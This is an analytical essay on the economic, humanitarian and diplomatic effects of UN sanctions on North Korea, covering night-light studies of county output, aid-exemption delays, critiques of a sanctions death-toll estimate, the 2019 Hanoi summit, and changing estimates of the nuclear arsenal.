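Researchers used the brightness of 174 counties in satellite images taken at about 1:30 a.m. as a stand-in for output. Defectors told them that street lights outside Pyongyang go off before midnight, so most of the remaining light probably comes from power plants and factories with night shifts.

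Kim and colleagues also had to find out which industries each county had. A South Korean research institute had recorded all 2,960 companies named in two North Korean state newspapers since 2000. From that list, Kim and colleagues took the manufacturers and power plants that the newspapers had mentioned by 2015, and treated frequent mentions as a sign of size.

They then calculated each county's exposure in two steps. For each industry, they worked out the share *S* of its 2011–2015 exports that the Council later banned. This was 0.999 for textiles but only 0.029 for motor vehicles. A county's exposure is the average of these shares across its firms, with each firm weighted by its number of mentions, *M*:

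exposure = sum of [ln(1 + *M*) × *S*] ÷ sum of ln(1 + *M*)

Take an invented county with a textile mill that the papers mentioned 19 times and a truck factory they mentioned 4 times. The weights are ln 20 = 3.00 and ln 5 = 1.61, so the exposure is

(3.00 × 0.999 + 1.61 × 0.029) ÷ 4.61 = 0.66

Taking the logarithm of mentions keeps one famous factory from dominating its county's result. The result would be 0.83 if raw mentions were the weights and 0.51 if both firms counted equally.

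Newspaper mentions are a crude measure of size, since state papers may write about showpiece factories and ignore ordinary ones. But the main result holds under all three weightings, and counties with more mentions also had more people and brighter lights. Random errors in measuring exposure would make the sanctions look less harmful than they were, so using newspaper mentions probably doesn't overestimate the damage.

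A second measure covers lost inputs, such as imported machine parts. North Korea has no published table of what its industries buy from each other, so Kim and colleagues used China's 2002 table. On this measure textiles score 0.039 and motor vehicles 0.704, which gives the invented county a score of 0.27.

### Darker counties and dearer goods

Between 2013 and 2019, every extra 10 percentage points of exposure to the export bans was associated with about 2.9 per cent less light. Kim and colleagues converted light into output using Chinese counties of similar brightness and population density, where a 1 per cent change in light was associated with a 0.419 per cent change in GDP. Ten points of exposure therefore reduced a county's manufacturing output by about 1.2 per cent. The hypothetical county would have lost about 8 per cent compared with a county with no exposure.

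Exposed and unexposed counties followed much the same trend before the sanctions, which supports the idea that the bans caused the difference. In 2016 the exposed counties grew brighter, perhaps because factories rushed to export before the next ban. But when Kim and colleagues controlled for each county's brightness in 2015 and other local characteristics, the effect shrank to about a third of its size. It remained statistically significant, but differences between counties that predate the sanctions may explain part of the original estimate.

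The evidence on lost inputs is weaker. Counties that relied on banned imports had been getting brighter at night from 2013 to 2015, possibly because a ten-year plan favoured heavy industry. The estimated effect of losing inputs is too small to tell apart from chance when measured from 2013, but more than twice as large and statistically significant when measured from 2014. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on whether those counties would have kept growing without the sanctions, which is unknown.

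Market prices provide separate evidence that the import bans mattered. A South Korean company has contacts who record prices every week at markets in six North Korean cities. After the bans, prices rose by 38 per cent for goods that North Korea could no longer import, but barely changed for goods under no ban. Goods that it could no longer export did not become clearly cheaper, although their makers had lost their foreign customers. The 38 per cent figure is based on only eight products. Kim and colleagues have published their code and data, but they agreed with the company not to name the products.

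They also report that these prices did not rise in Pyongyang, and suspect that the government moved goods there to keep the elite content. Their regression supports this only weakly. It implies that prices rose by about 43 per cent in the other five cities and 17 per cent in the capital, but the difference could be due to chance.

### From counties to the whole country

A comparison between counties misses any harm that all of them share. If a textile town can no longer afford bricks from the next county, the brickmaker loses too, even though the sanctions don't ban bricks. To estimate the national loss, Kim and colleagues built a model in which counties trade with each other and with the outside world. Workers in the model cannot move to another county. They also cannot change industries after the sanctions, because defectors said changing jobs is difficult.

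An export ban in the model removes the banned share of foreign demand. An import ban raises the cost of foreign goods because buyers have fewer to choose from. If the Council bans a share *S* of an industry's imports, that cost is multiplied by

(1 − *S*)<sup>−1/5</sup>

Kim and colleagues chose the exponent to match the price rises in the markets. With that exponent, banning half of the imports raises the cost by 15 per cent, banning 95 per cent raises it by 82 per cent, and banning 99.9 per cent, as with machinery, quadruples it. The cost therefore rises most steeply when the last few legal products are banned.

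In this model, the export bans alone cut manufacturing output by 6.4 per cent, and the export and import bans together cut it by 12.9 per cent. Real income, meaning manufacturing workers' pay adjusted for prices, falls by 7.7 per cent under the export bans and 15.3 per cent under both. One line of the working paper gives the last figure as 15.9, but the published article has 15.3. The income figures exclude household earnings from farming or private trade.

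The 12.9 per cent figure is uncertain, partly because about half of it comes from the import bans, for which the evidence from night lights is weak. The model is also poor at predicting which counties lost the most. Where it predicts that one county's output fell by 10 per cent more than another's, the lights show a difference of only about 2 per cent on average. Kim and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong, though errors in their data would also weaken the match. In another version of the model, the government subsidises industries that lost imported inputs. Output then falls by only 9.6 per cent, but income falls by 16.5 per cent because households pay for the subsidies through taxes.

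The study also leaves out mining, so it does not measure the direct effect of the coal ban.

### The trade deficit and a full embargo

A country that loses its exports would normally have to cut its imports too, because it runs out of foreign currency. North Korea's trade deficit instead grew from 18 per cent of its pre-sanction exports to 58 per cent in 2018. The model treats this deficit as a gift from abroad, which keeps up demand and lets factories go on buying materials. Kim and colleagues calculated what would have happened to manufacturing output with a smaller gift:

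| Trade deficit after the sanctions | Export bans only | Export and import bans | Full embargo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in 2018 | −6.4% | −12.9% | – |
| Same as before the sanctions | −12.6% | −18.6% | – |
| None | −16.1% | −22.0% | −43.7% |

The deficit had therefore reduced the loss by as much as 9 percentage points. Recorded trade probably overstates this effect, because smuggled coal paid for some of the imports. If so, the true deficit was smaller and the model's estimate of the loss would be more than 12.9 per cent.

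The 43.7 per cent loss under a full embargo should be compared with the 22.0 per cent loss above it in the table, because neither case allows a trade deficit. With balanced trade and the existing bans, North Korea would still have about a tenth of its former trade. Losing that tenth would roughly double the damage, because it would include the goods that are hardest for North Korea to make itself.

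The estimated loss from a total embargo depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace foreign goods with domestic ones. Kim and colleagues estimate it at 1.4, which is low. Suppose that domestic goods make up 80 per cent of spending in an industry and that their prices stay the same. A total import ban would then raise average costs by 75 per cent with an elasticity of 1.4, but by only 6 per cent with an elasticity of 5, a value that other trade research supports. The 1.4 comes from how North Korean counties reacted to partial bans, so the embargo estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. It is good evidence that the last part of a country's trade is the most valuable, but a rough guide to the size of the loss.

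### Which places lost most

Lee (2016), in *International Isolation and Regional Inequality*, found that earlier sanctions had hurt Pyongyang less than the rest of North Korea. Lee divided the country into 47,820 squares, tracked their brightness at night from 1992 to 2013, and built an index that rises by one point each time other countries tighten a type of sanction and falls by one when they ease it. Each extra point widened the gap in brightness between Pyongyang and the rest of the country by 1.9 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent of GDP. Manufacturing cities gained about 1 per cent relative to other places. Sinuiju, the main trading city on the Chinese border, gained more than 10 per cent because trade shifted towards China, which was not enforcing the sanctions.

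Lee's index gives a minor travel ban the same weight as a major trade ban. The index also fell through the 1990s and rose in the 2000s, so anything else that fell and rose at the same times could produce similar results. Lee wrote in the working paper that sanctions increase regional inequality, but in the 2018 version of *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* wrote only that they may increase it.

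Lee may also have underestimated sharp local changes by using older satellite data. Kim, Gibson and Boe-Gibson (2024), in *Measurement errors in popular night lights data may bias estimated impacts*, compared these data with a newer satellite series, using the 2016 closure of the Kaesong Industrial Complex as a test. In the newer series, the area lost 50 per cent of its light. In the older series, the drop is far smaller and hard to measure, partly because the images are blurred.

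Later studies of night light agree that Pyongyang fared better than most of the country under sanctions, but they disagree about mining areas. *Efficacy of Economic Sanctions against North Korea*, published by a South Korean research institute, covers the eight UN resolutions from 2012 to 2019 and finds that each one widened Pyongyang's lead in brightness by about 0.4 per cent. Mining areas also became relatively brighter. But *Are Economic Sanctions against North Korea Effective?* (2021), a study of 25 cities, finds that growth in night light slowed from 2016, and that coal-mining cities and inland cities with little industry suffered most. Growth slowed only slightly in Pyongyang and the cities near China.

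The two findings on mining are compatible if the effect changed over time. Until 2016, the Council did not restrict coal and China bought increasing amounts of it, so mining areas could thrive while the list of sanctions grew. Lee's data fit this explanation, because the advantage of mining areas disappears after controlling for world coal prices. Once China stopped buying, the same areas stood to lose the most.

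### The Bank of Korea's estimates

The Bank of Korea estimates the output of the whole economy, including mines and farms, by valuing estimates of North Korean production at South Korean prices. By its figures, mining shrank by 11.0 per cent in 2017 and 17.8 per cent in 2018, when it accounted for more than half of the fall in GDP. Kim and colleagues left out mining, the industry that lost the most output by the Bank's figures.

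The two sources give fairly close figures for manufacturing. The Bank's yearly figures add up to a fall of 16.3 per cent from 2017 to 2019, compared with 12.9 per cent in the model. A shift of resources to the weapons programmes, for example, may explain some of the difference. Manufacturing made up about a fifth of the economy, so a fall of 12.9 per cent would directly reduce GDP by less than 3 per cent.

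The Bank's breakdown is also stronger evidence than the night lights that the import bans reduced output. Heavy industry, which needs imported machinery and parts, shrank by 12.4 per cent in 2018. Light industry, which includes clothing, shrank by only 2.6 per cent, although the Council had just banned textile exports.

38 North's *Why and How Estimates of North Korean GDP* (2024) argues that the Bank of Korea's method overstates the strength of the North's economy. The Bank estimates that GDP fell by 8.4 per cent from 2017 to 2022. Byung-Yeon Kim, an economist at Seoul National University, puts the fall at 25 per cent, based on testimony from defectors that household incomes had halved. 38 North attributes much of the gap to unpaid labour, such as the weeks that students spend planting rice for the state.

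This objection is only partly right, because GDP should count rice even if the students who planted it weren't paid. But unpaid labour can make households poorer while output holds up, so the Bank's figures are a poor measure of living standards. A better objection is that the Bank assumes the ratio of value added to output is the same in North Korean factories as in South Korean ones. If a North Korean factory replaces a good imported part with a worse one that costs more to make, it adds less value, but the Bank's estimate may not change.

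### Sanctions or the closed border?

North Korea's border closure in January 2020 probably restricted its trade more than UN sanctions had. The table shows the Bank of Korea's growth estimates and the level of GDP they imply. The figures up to 2019 come from the Bank's releases, including *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2019* (2020). Later figures come from NewsTomato's *지난해 북한 경제 3.5% 성장…1인당 국민소득 187.3만원* (2026) and The Kathmandu Post's *North Korea posts fastest growth in 8 years in 2024* (2025).

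| Year | GDP growth | GDP (2016 = 100) | Sanctions and other events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | +3.9% | 100 | First sectoral sanctions, but coal exports continue |
| 2017 | −3.5% | 97 | Bans on coal, seafood and textiles |
| 2018 | −4.1% | 93 | All trade bans in force |
| 2019 | +0.4% | 93 | No new bans |
| 2020 | −4.5% | 89 | Border closes in January |
| 2021 | Slight fall | 89 | Border closed |
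| 2022 | −0.2% | 88 | COVID-19 outbreak and lockdown |
| 2023 | +3.1% | 91 | North Korean weapons reach Russian troops in Ukraine |
| 2024 | +3.7% | 95 | Treaty with Russia |
| 2025 | +3.5% | 98 | Growing trade with China and Russia |

Kim and colleagues' data end in 2019, so the pandemic cannot have affected their results. The Bank estimates that GDP fell by about 7 per cent between 2016 and 2019, and by another 5 per cent in the three years after the border closed. Some of the first fall may have been a return to normal after 2016, when electricity output jumped by 22 per cent.

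The economy had stopped shrinking in 2019 with every trade ban in force, which suggests that the border closure caused most of the second fall. But the sanctions could have had a delayed effect. Machines wear out when a country can't import spare parts, and 38 North argues that years of trade deficits, followed by the closure, forced the government to use up its foreign currency reserves. The two causes are very hard to separate after 2020. Byung-Yeon Kim's estimate of a 25 per cent fall covers both, so it doesn't measure the effect of the sanctions alone.

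### The recovery since 2023

North Korea's economy has grown by more than 3 per cent a year for three years in a row, although the Council has not lifted any of the trade bans. A Bank of Korea official said that GDP had passed its 2017 level, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). But the economy had already shrunk in 2017, and the Bank's growth rates imply that GDP is still about 2 per cent below its 2016 level. GDP per person has fallen further, because the population has grown since then.

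Legal exports played little part in the recovery. They reached $470 million in 2025, about a quarter of their 2017 value, with much of the growth in wigs, feathers and toys, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Effect of North Korea-Russia Economic Cooperation*. The Bank of Korea instead credits cooperation with Russia, more trade with China, and state construction projects. In 2024 Kim Jong Un began a programme to build factories in 20 cities and counties every year for ten years. Factories also made weapons for Russia, and the Bank believes arms exports increased demand in related industries, according to NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth*. The growth figures leave out pay earned by North Korean troops and workers abroad, because it counts towards national income but not GDP.

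Jones reports that heavy industry grew by 10.7 per cent in 2024, the most since the Bank's estimates began in 1991. Heavy industry makes up about 14 per cent of the economy, so it contributed roughly 1.5 percentage points of that year's 3.7 per cent growth. Weapons production must have directly contributed less than that, since heavy industry also supplies the building projects.

Night lights also suggest that the arms trade raised output. Zhang and Ito (2025), in *Illuminating Dark Deals*, used the same newspaper database as Kim and colleagues to identify 25 centres of heavy industry. After September 2022, when American officials first said that Russia was buying North Korean shells, these places became 5.9 per cent brighter relative to the rest of the country. They convert this into a gain of 1.8 to 2.5 per cent in local GDP.

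The timing is a weak point. The data start in January 2022, so the "before" period lasts only eight months and includes a national lockdown. Factory towns might have recovered faster than farming areas even without Russian orders. Reports of North Korean weapons at the front came only in the autumn of 2023, and the lights did not clearly jump around Kim's meeting with Vladimir Putin that September. Arms exports are still a likely cause, because nobody has found another foreign customer for North Korea's heavy industry in those years.

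Prices in won have risen even as output has grown. According to Jones, a dollar cost about 8,000 North Korean won at the end of the pandemic and more than 40,000 by August 2025. The price of a kilogram of rice rose from about 4,000 won to 20,000. That was about 50 cents both times, so people with foreign currency hardly noticed the change, while those paid in won could buy far less unless their wages kept up.

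## What the sanctions did to civilians and to aid

The UN Security Council stated in eight resolutions on North Korea between 2009 and 2017 that it did not intend the sanctions to harm civilians. It repeated this in paragraph 25 of Resolution 2397 and let the 1718 Committee exempt aid work case by case. In the two paragraphs before that, the Council blamed the hardship in North Korea on a government that spent scarce resources on weapons.

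The statement describes the Council's intentions but sets no limit on harm. *The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea* (Féron, Eriksson Fortier and colleagues, 2019) points out that neither the Committee nor the Panel of Experts had explicit instructions to monitor how the sanctions affected the population. Korea Peace Now (2019), a women's campaign for a Korean peace agreement, commissioned the study, which concludes that the sanctions obstructed life-saving aid.

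### How a ban on metal held up aid

After the Security Council banned machinery and metals in December 2017, aid organisations needed an exemption for much of their equipment, though they never needed UN permission to send food or medicine. *The Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK* (Ryder, Ham and Park, 2025) counts 59 categories of blocked goods, including 19 medical ones, 19 for food and farming and 15 for clean water. The list includes syringes, nail clippers, wheelchairs and water pumps.

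Officials seem to have applied the ban more widely than its wording required. Ryder and colleagues list X-ray machines as blocked under customs code 9022, which is in chapter 90, although the ban ends at chapter 89. Féron and colleagues infer from a list the Panel compiled that any item with a metal part was treated as banned. To be safe, most organisations asked permission for everything they shipped.

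An applicant for an aid exemption had to specify every item, supplier, shipping route and recipient, and any later change could invalidate the approval. Any member of the Committee could block a request. In 2018 the average wait was 99 days, and the charity Concern Worldwide waited 165. An approval then lasted six months, but an aid project in North Korea takes at least nine to twelve months from raising the money to handing out the goods. Chinese customs sometimes stopped shipments that had UN approval. The Panel estimated that aid arrived nine to ten months late overall.

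North Korea's own hospitals had no way to apply for an exemption. Paragraph 25 allows the Committee to exempt purchases for any purpose consistent with the resolutions, which would have included theirs, but the Committee's guidelines provide only for requests on behalf of international and non-governmental organisations. A state hospital that needed a circuit board for an X-ray machine could not lawfully import one, even if it had the money.

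US rules, rather than the UN's, probably caused most of the delay to one aid project. Ignis Community, a charity, built a centre in Pyongyang for children with conditions such as cerebral palsy. Féron and colleagues blame Resolution 2397 for delaying its opening since 2016, but the Council did not adopt that resolution until the end of 2017. Ignis had begun applying for licences in 2015, and could ask the UN for an exemption only after it had its US licences.

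### Banks and donors

In August 2016 the UN approved a banking route for aid money from Commerzbank in Germany, through Sputnik Bank in Russia, to North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. Commerzbank withdrew in September 2017 because it feared breaking the sanctions by accident, and no other bank took its place. The International Peace Institute (2019) found that aid organisations still had no banking channel two years later. In February 2022 the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Council that the problem continued, according to the United Nations' *Concerned by Unintended Negative Impact of Sanctions*.

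Even when the Council permitted a transfer, a bank could refuse it to avoid the risk of American penalties, so some aid workers carried cash into the country instead. Fida, a Finnish charity, ended two decades of work there in 2019, and its food and health projects lost €414,000 a year in funding.

Donors also gave very little. UN agencies asked for $111 million for North Korea in 2018 and received $27.2 million. By 2024 only Switzerland, Sweden and Norway were contributing, and they gave $2.8 million in total. Ryder and colleagues argue that the sanctions discouraged donations, though they do not forbid them. UN appeals fell short by an average of 57.3 per cent from 2011 to 2014, when there were fewer than 20 new blacklistings a year, and by 72.6 per cent from 2016 to 2018, when there were more than 80.

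This comparison leaves out 2015, the year before the sectoral sanctions began, when the appeal fell 79 per cent short. The gap was smaller in 2017, at 69 per cent, although the Council passed three of its five sectoral resolutions that year. The sanctions may have helped keep donors away, but many had already stopped giving.

### Farms and women's jobs

North Korea produced 4.95 million tonnes of food in 2018, 16 per cent less than in 2016. Féron and colleagues report that two UN food agencies named restrictions on fuel, machinery and spare parts among the causes. Farmers lacked the pumps to protect their crops from drought, and the lack of tractors and threshers slowed their work and increased harvest losses.

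The agencies also noted that the country's oil use fell from 3.8 million tonnes in 1991 to 0.75 million in 2017. The UN oil caps came into force only at the end of that period, so they cannot explain the fall. Bad weather, including record low rainfall in 2017, also hurt farming, and the harvest figures alone do not separate its effect from that of the sanctions.

The textile ban mainly affected women, who held 82 per cent of jobs in textiles and clothing at the 2008 census. The coal ban mainly affected men, since women made up 36 per cent of workers in mining and quarrying. The census has no separate figure for fishing, but women made up 53 per cent of workers in farming, forestry and fishing together.

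Women also did most of the trading in North Korea's markets and held 89 per cent of retail jobs. In a survey of refugees, only 4 per cent of women said they had got food through a workplace or state rations between 2006 and 2011, compared with 37 per cent of men. Women therefore had more to lose when their customers' incomes fell.

Féron and colleagues describe a shoe company in the north-east that once employed more than 140 people, mostly women, and was down to 46. They attribute its losses, including the end of its exports in 2011, to UN sanctions. But the Council did not ban any ordinary civilian exports until 2016, so something else must have stopped the shoe exports. Féron and colleagues do not estimate how many jobs disappeared in total.

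They also argue that sanctions increase domestic violence and trafficking. Their main evidence comes from other countries, such as Iraq and Haiti, and from a study of 146 countries that ends in 2005. For North Korea, they cite a UN inquiry that linked such abuses to economic hardship, but it reported in 2014, before the trade bans. The argument is plausible, but this evidence can't show that the bans made violence worse.

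### The estimate of 3,968 deaths

Féron and colleagues estimate that delays and funding gaps in UN aid programmes may have caused 3,968 deaths in 2018, including those of 3,193 children under five. The calculation first appeared in 38 North's *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid* (2019). Kee Park, a doctor who has worked on health projects in North Korea, co-wrote both of these sources and the 2025 chapter with Ryder and Ham, so the three are not independent.

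For each of four programmes, the researchers compared how many people the UN had planned to reach with how many it reached. They then used published studies to estimate how many of the people it missed would have survived with help.

| Programme | People the UN planned to reach | People it missed | Estimated deaths | Deaths attributed to delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment of severe malnutrition in young children | 60,000 | 5,000 | 1,650 | 223 |
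| Vitamin A for young children | 1,600,000 | 83,565 | 343 | 46 |
| Water and sanitation | 356,891 | 91,891 | 703 | 95 |
| Emergency kits for childbirth | 341,500 | 337,750 | 1,272 | 172 |
| Total | 2,358,391 | 518,206 | 3,968 | 535 |

To find the share due to delays, they assumed that every programme ran at half capacity during an average wait of 99 days:

3,968 × (99 ÷ 365) × 0.5 ≈ 538

The published figure is 535, and the difference is probably due to rounding. 38 North attributes the other 87 per cent of the deaths to a lack of money. So even if every number in the table is right, the exemption process caused only about one in seven of the deaths.

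The delay figure is less reliable than it looks because it applies the same assumption to all four programmes. Half of the 535 deaths are attributed to delays in the malnutrition and vitamin programmes, which presumably relied mostly on food and supplements that needed no exemption.

The childbirth figure depends on how many newborns would have died anyway. The researchers assumed that the kits prevent 35.5 per cent of newborn deaths. Their estimate of 1,200 infant deaths then implies a death rate of about 10 per 1,000 births:

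337,750 × 0.010 × 0.355 ≈ 1,200

Ryder and colleagues give a rate of 7.7 for 2019, which would reduce the result to about 920. Féron and colleagues also describe North Korea's delivery care as excellent. If so, the kits would probably save fewer lives there than in the places where researchers studied them.

The two versions differ on how many people the water programmes failed to reach. Féron and colleagues give 91,891, while 38 North gives 265,000, which Féron's table lists as the number reached. Both report 703 deaths. If that death toll was calculated from the 265,000 figure, the correct number would be about 244.

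Other gaps lower the estimate, which leaves out private aid groups, most adults, and patients whose hospitals could not buy equipment. 38 North calls its total a minimum, but because there are errors in both directions, it could be too high or too low. The researchers write that they wanted to change how people think about sanctions, not to provide a definitive count.

### Faster exemptions and Resolution 2664

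In August 2018 the 1718 Committee issued new guidelines that let UN agencies, the Red Cross and organisations with a record of approved requests apply for exemptions directly instead of going through a government. The average wait fell from 99 days in 2018 to 15 days in 2019, and approvals rose from 15 to 38, according to NK News. Aid groups had complained of American obstruction in 2018, so a change in US policy may explain part of the improvement.

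The Committee later set itself a two-day limit for deciding on COVID-19 aid, and extended exemptions from six months to nine, and sometimes to eighteen. But it left the basic system in place. In March 2019 the UN Panel of Experts recommended a list of harmless goods that would need no exemption, and aid groups were still asking for such a list three years later.

In December 2022 the Council adopted Resolution 2664, which the United States and Ireland had proposed. *Developments within the UN System (2022)* (Sommario, 2024) describes it as a humanitarian exemption to asset freezes. It lets aid groups deal with blacklisted organisations when their work requires it. One group, for instance, had told the Panel that it insured its vehicles with a blacklisted company because no other insurer was allowed to operate in North Korea.

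The resolution does not lift the ban on machinery and metals, so an organisation that wants to send a water pump still has to apply for an exemption. In 2023 the World Health Organization obtained one for oxygen concentrators. Ryder and colleagues suggest that such requests continue because aid groups find the new rules unclear, but the resolution's narrow scope is a simpler explanation.

### The government's share of the blame

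The strongest evidence against blaming the sanctions is that North Korea closed its border. From early 2020 the closure stopped virtually all aid shipments, including medicine and protective equipment, and every foreign aid worker left. Some UN exemptions expired before anyone could use them. The government also turned down almost three million vaccine doses in 2021. By then the Committee was approving exemption requests quickly, so the closure must have blocked far more aid than the exemption process did.

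The sanctions still made matters worse. One aid group left more than 60 per cent of its budget unspent because it had no bank and no visitors carrying cash. Ryder and colleagues estimate that 40 per cent of North Koreans lacked secure access to food before the pandemic, and probably over 60 per cent during it. The two figures come from different organisations, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

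Critics of the government also point to its spending on weapons. The government could have afforded much more aid itself, since the whole UN appeal for 2018 equalled about 4 per cent of North Korea's spending on imports that year. Ryder and colleagues reply that it spent about 6.1 per cent of GDP on health, more than the 5.4 per cent average for low- and middle-income countries. But North Korea's GDP is very small, and the country is also among the world's highest military spenders relative to its size.

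The government's priorities can explain why clinics had little money, but not why they were forbidden to import equipment. In 2022 the Panel concluded that UN sanctions had unintentionally worsened problems caused by the government's economic mismanagement, though it said the effect of the sanctions was difficult to isolate.

### What research on mortality can show

Data from many countries might help to separate the effects of sanctions from those of bad government. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2025), Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They estimate that unilateral sanctions, meaning those imposed by the United States or the European Union without a parallel UN regime, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000).

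Governments often impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Rodríguez and colleagues gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, and found that death rates had not started to rise before the sanctions. They also used differences in UN voting to predict which countries the United States and Europe would sanction. This method works only if a country's foreign policy is not linked to its death rate in some other way, such as through bad economic policy. The link between sanctions and mortality held in most of their tests for this.

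Rodríguez and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions in any age group. They warn against concluding that UN sanctions are harmless, because their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

The finding is also of little use for understanding North Korea. The main analysis records UN sanctions only as present or absent, so it treats a narrow set of measures the same as a ban on most of a country's trade. The estimate for unilateral sanctions does not help either, because American sanctions on North Korea have run alongside UN sanctions since 2006 and so do not meet the study's definition of unilateral.

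National health figures are no more conclusive. The share of North Korean children too short for their age fell from 28 per cent in 2012 to 19 per cent in 2017 and 17 per cent in 2020. But Ryder and colleagues also report that deaths in childbirth rose from 85 per 100,000 births in 2014 to 106 in 2019. The most recent figures come from the North Korean government.

In March 2019 the Panel asked the UN to assess the humanitarian impact of the sanctions. Russia wanted the resolution renewing the Panel's mandate to address that impact, and its disagreement with the United States delayed the vote by several weeks, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2019). The UN had still not carried out a formal assessment when Ryder and colleagues published their chapter in November 2025.

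## What happened to the weapons programmes and to enforcement

When the Security Council adopted its last trade bans in December 2017, North Korea had perhaps 10 to 20 nuclear warheads. Recent estimates run from about 50 to 120. The sanctions therefore failed in their stated purpose of making the government give up its weapons. But they did affect what it was willing to offer in negotiations. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close his main nuclear site in return for relief from the sectoral sanctions.

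### Why the tests stopped

After the intercontinental missile launch of 29 November 2017, Kim declared his nuclear force complete. On 1 January 2018 he proposed talks with South Korea. In April he announced an end to nuclear and intercontinental missile tests, and in May North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site. Kim met Donald Trump in Singapore in June and signed a short statement that promised to work towards denuclearisation but set no timetable. North Korea resumed short-range launches in May 2019 but did not launch another intercontinental missile until 2022.

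Writing while these events were under way, Keough and colleagues offered two explanations for North Korea's willingness to talk. Either the sanctions had pressured it into talking, or it wanted quick economic relief while it kept developing its weapons. A common version of the second view is that Kim could stop testing because he had finished the tests he needed.

The timing fits the first explanation poorly. Kim made his offer to South Korea ten days after the Council adopted Resolution 2397 and three weeks after the grace period for textile contracts ended. Most of the 86 per cent fall in exports in 2018 was still to come. But he could foresee it, and a government that expects to lose most of its export income has a reason to negotiate early.

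Kim gave the second explanation in April 2018, when he told his party that the country no longer needed tests. But North Korea had flown its largest missile only once, on a steep path that did not show whether a warhead would survive re-entry at full range. It later tested new intercontinental missiles, including a solid-fuel model in 2023, so the programme was not finished. It had probably advanced far enough for Kim to pause testing without looking weak. Trump's threats of war and South Korean president Moon Jae-in's eagerness for talks also contributed to the pause.

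If sanctions had mattered little to Kim, he would have had no reason to make their removal his main demand once talks began.

### The Hanoi summit

Trump and Kim met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019 and left without an agreement. Trump told reporters that North Korea had wanted all sanctions lifted in exchange for closing only part of its nuclear programme. That night North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, disputed this at a press conference. He said North Korea had asked for partial relief, covering five of the eleven UN resolutions and only the provisions in them that hurt the civilian economy and people's livelihoods. In return, he said, it had offered to permanently dismantle all plutonium and uranium production facilities at Yongbyon, with American experts present. It had also offered to put its halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests in writing.

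The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The five resolutions Ri referred to were evidently the sectoral ones of 2016 and 2017. They were less than half of the sanctions resolutions but accounted for nearly all of the money at stake, because they banned products that had made up about 88 per cent of North Korea's exports. A senior American official confirmed soon afterwards that North Korea had not asked for an end to the sanctions on weapons, and said the rest were worth billions of dollars.

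They also disagreed about what Yongbyon was worth. The site held North Korea's only known source of plutonium and a large plant for enriching uranium, so closing it would have slowed the growth of the arsenal. But it would have left every existing warhead and missile in place, along with at least one other enrichment plant. Trump said he had raised a second site and that the North Koreans seemed surprised the Americans knew of it. He wanted a deal covering the whole programme.

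Kim's request is the best evidence that sectoral sanctions had bargaining value. He was prepared to give up something of military importance to end them, and he did not ask for relief from the older, targeted measures. But the United States was counting on the trade bans to get complete disarmament, and if it had exchanged almost all of them for Yongbyon, it would have had little left to offer for the warheads. American negotiators seem to have looked for a smaller exchange later that year. Before talks in Stockholm in October, Vox reported a plan to suspend the bans on coal and textiles for three years in return for Yongbyon and probably an end to uranium enrichment. The North Koreans walked out of the talks after a day.

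An earlier case suggests that this kind of leverage weakens once it has been used. In 2007, as part of nuclear talks, the United States helped North Korea recover its frozen money from Banco Delta Asia. Joong-ho Kim's *A South Korean Perspective on the Impact of Sanctions* credits the freeze with bringing further steps towards denuclearisation, but adds that North Korea then learned to move money outside the official banking system.

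Wertz reports that after Hanoi the United States added North Korean targets to its own blacklist much more slowly, and that in March 2019 Trump announced on Twitter that he was cancelling new sanctions. At the end of that year, Kim said he no longer felt bound by his promise not to test.

### The arsenal then and now

Estimates of the arsenal are hard to compare because some count finished warheads and others count the weapons that North Korea could make from its plutonium and enriched uranium.

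| Date of estimate | Estimate | What it counts | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2018 | 10–20 | Warheads | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) |
| End of 2018 | Up to 37 | Weapons that the fissile material would allow | Researchers at Stanford University |
| January 2025 | About 50, with material for up to 40 more | Warheads and material | SIPRI |
| September 2025 | Up to 2,000 kg | Highly enriched uranium | South Korea's unification minister |
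| August 2026 | 57 | Weapons | Donald Trump |
| August 2026 | 80–120 | Weapons | South Korea's defence minister |

In August 2026, Trump told reporters that North Korea had 57 "very powerful" weapons. A day later, South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026), Ahn later said he had been citing a private research institute and could not give an official assessment.

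The higher range may be the number of weapons North Korea has enough material to build. A common rule of thumb is that a simple bomb needs 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and better designs need less. 2,000 kilograms would be enough for 80 weapons at 25 kilograms each, or about 118 at 17 kilograms each. That is almost exactly Ahn's range, although he did not explain how the institute calculated it. Trump's 57 is closer to SIPRI's count of assembled warheads.

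Shin Seung-ki, a researcher at a South Korean state defence institute, also distinguishes usable weapons from material. He estimates that North Korea built only a small number of warheads under its previous five-year defence plan, when its designs were between the prototype stage and first production. But he believes the number it could use has now risen considerably, as reported in *北 운용 핵탄두 상당히 증가…“김정은 핵 사용 오판 가능성 배제 못 해* (배, 2026).

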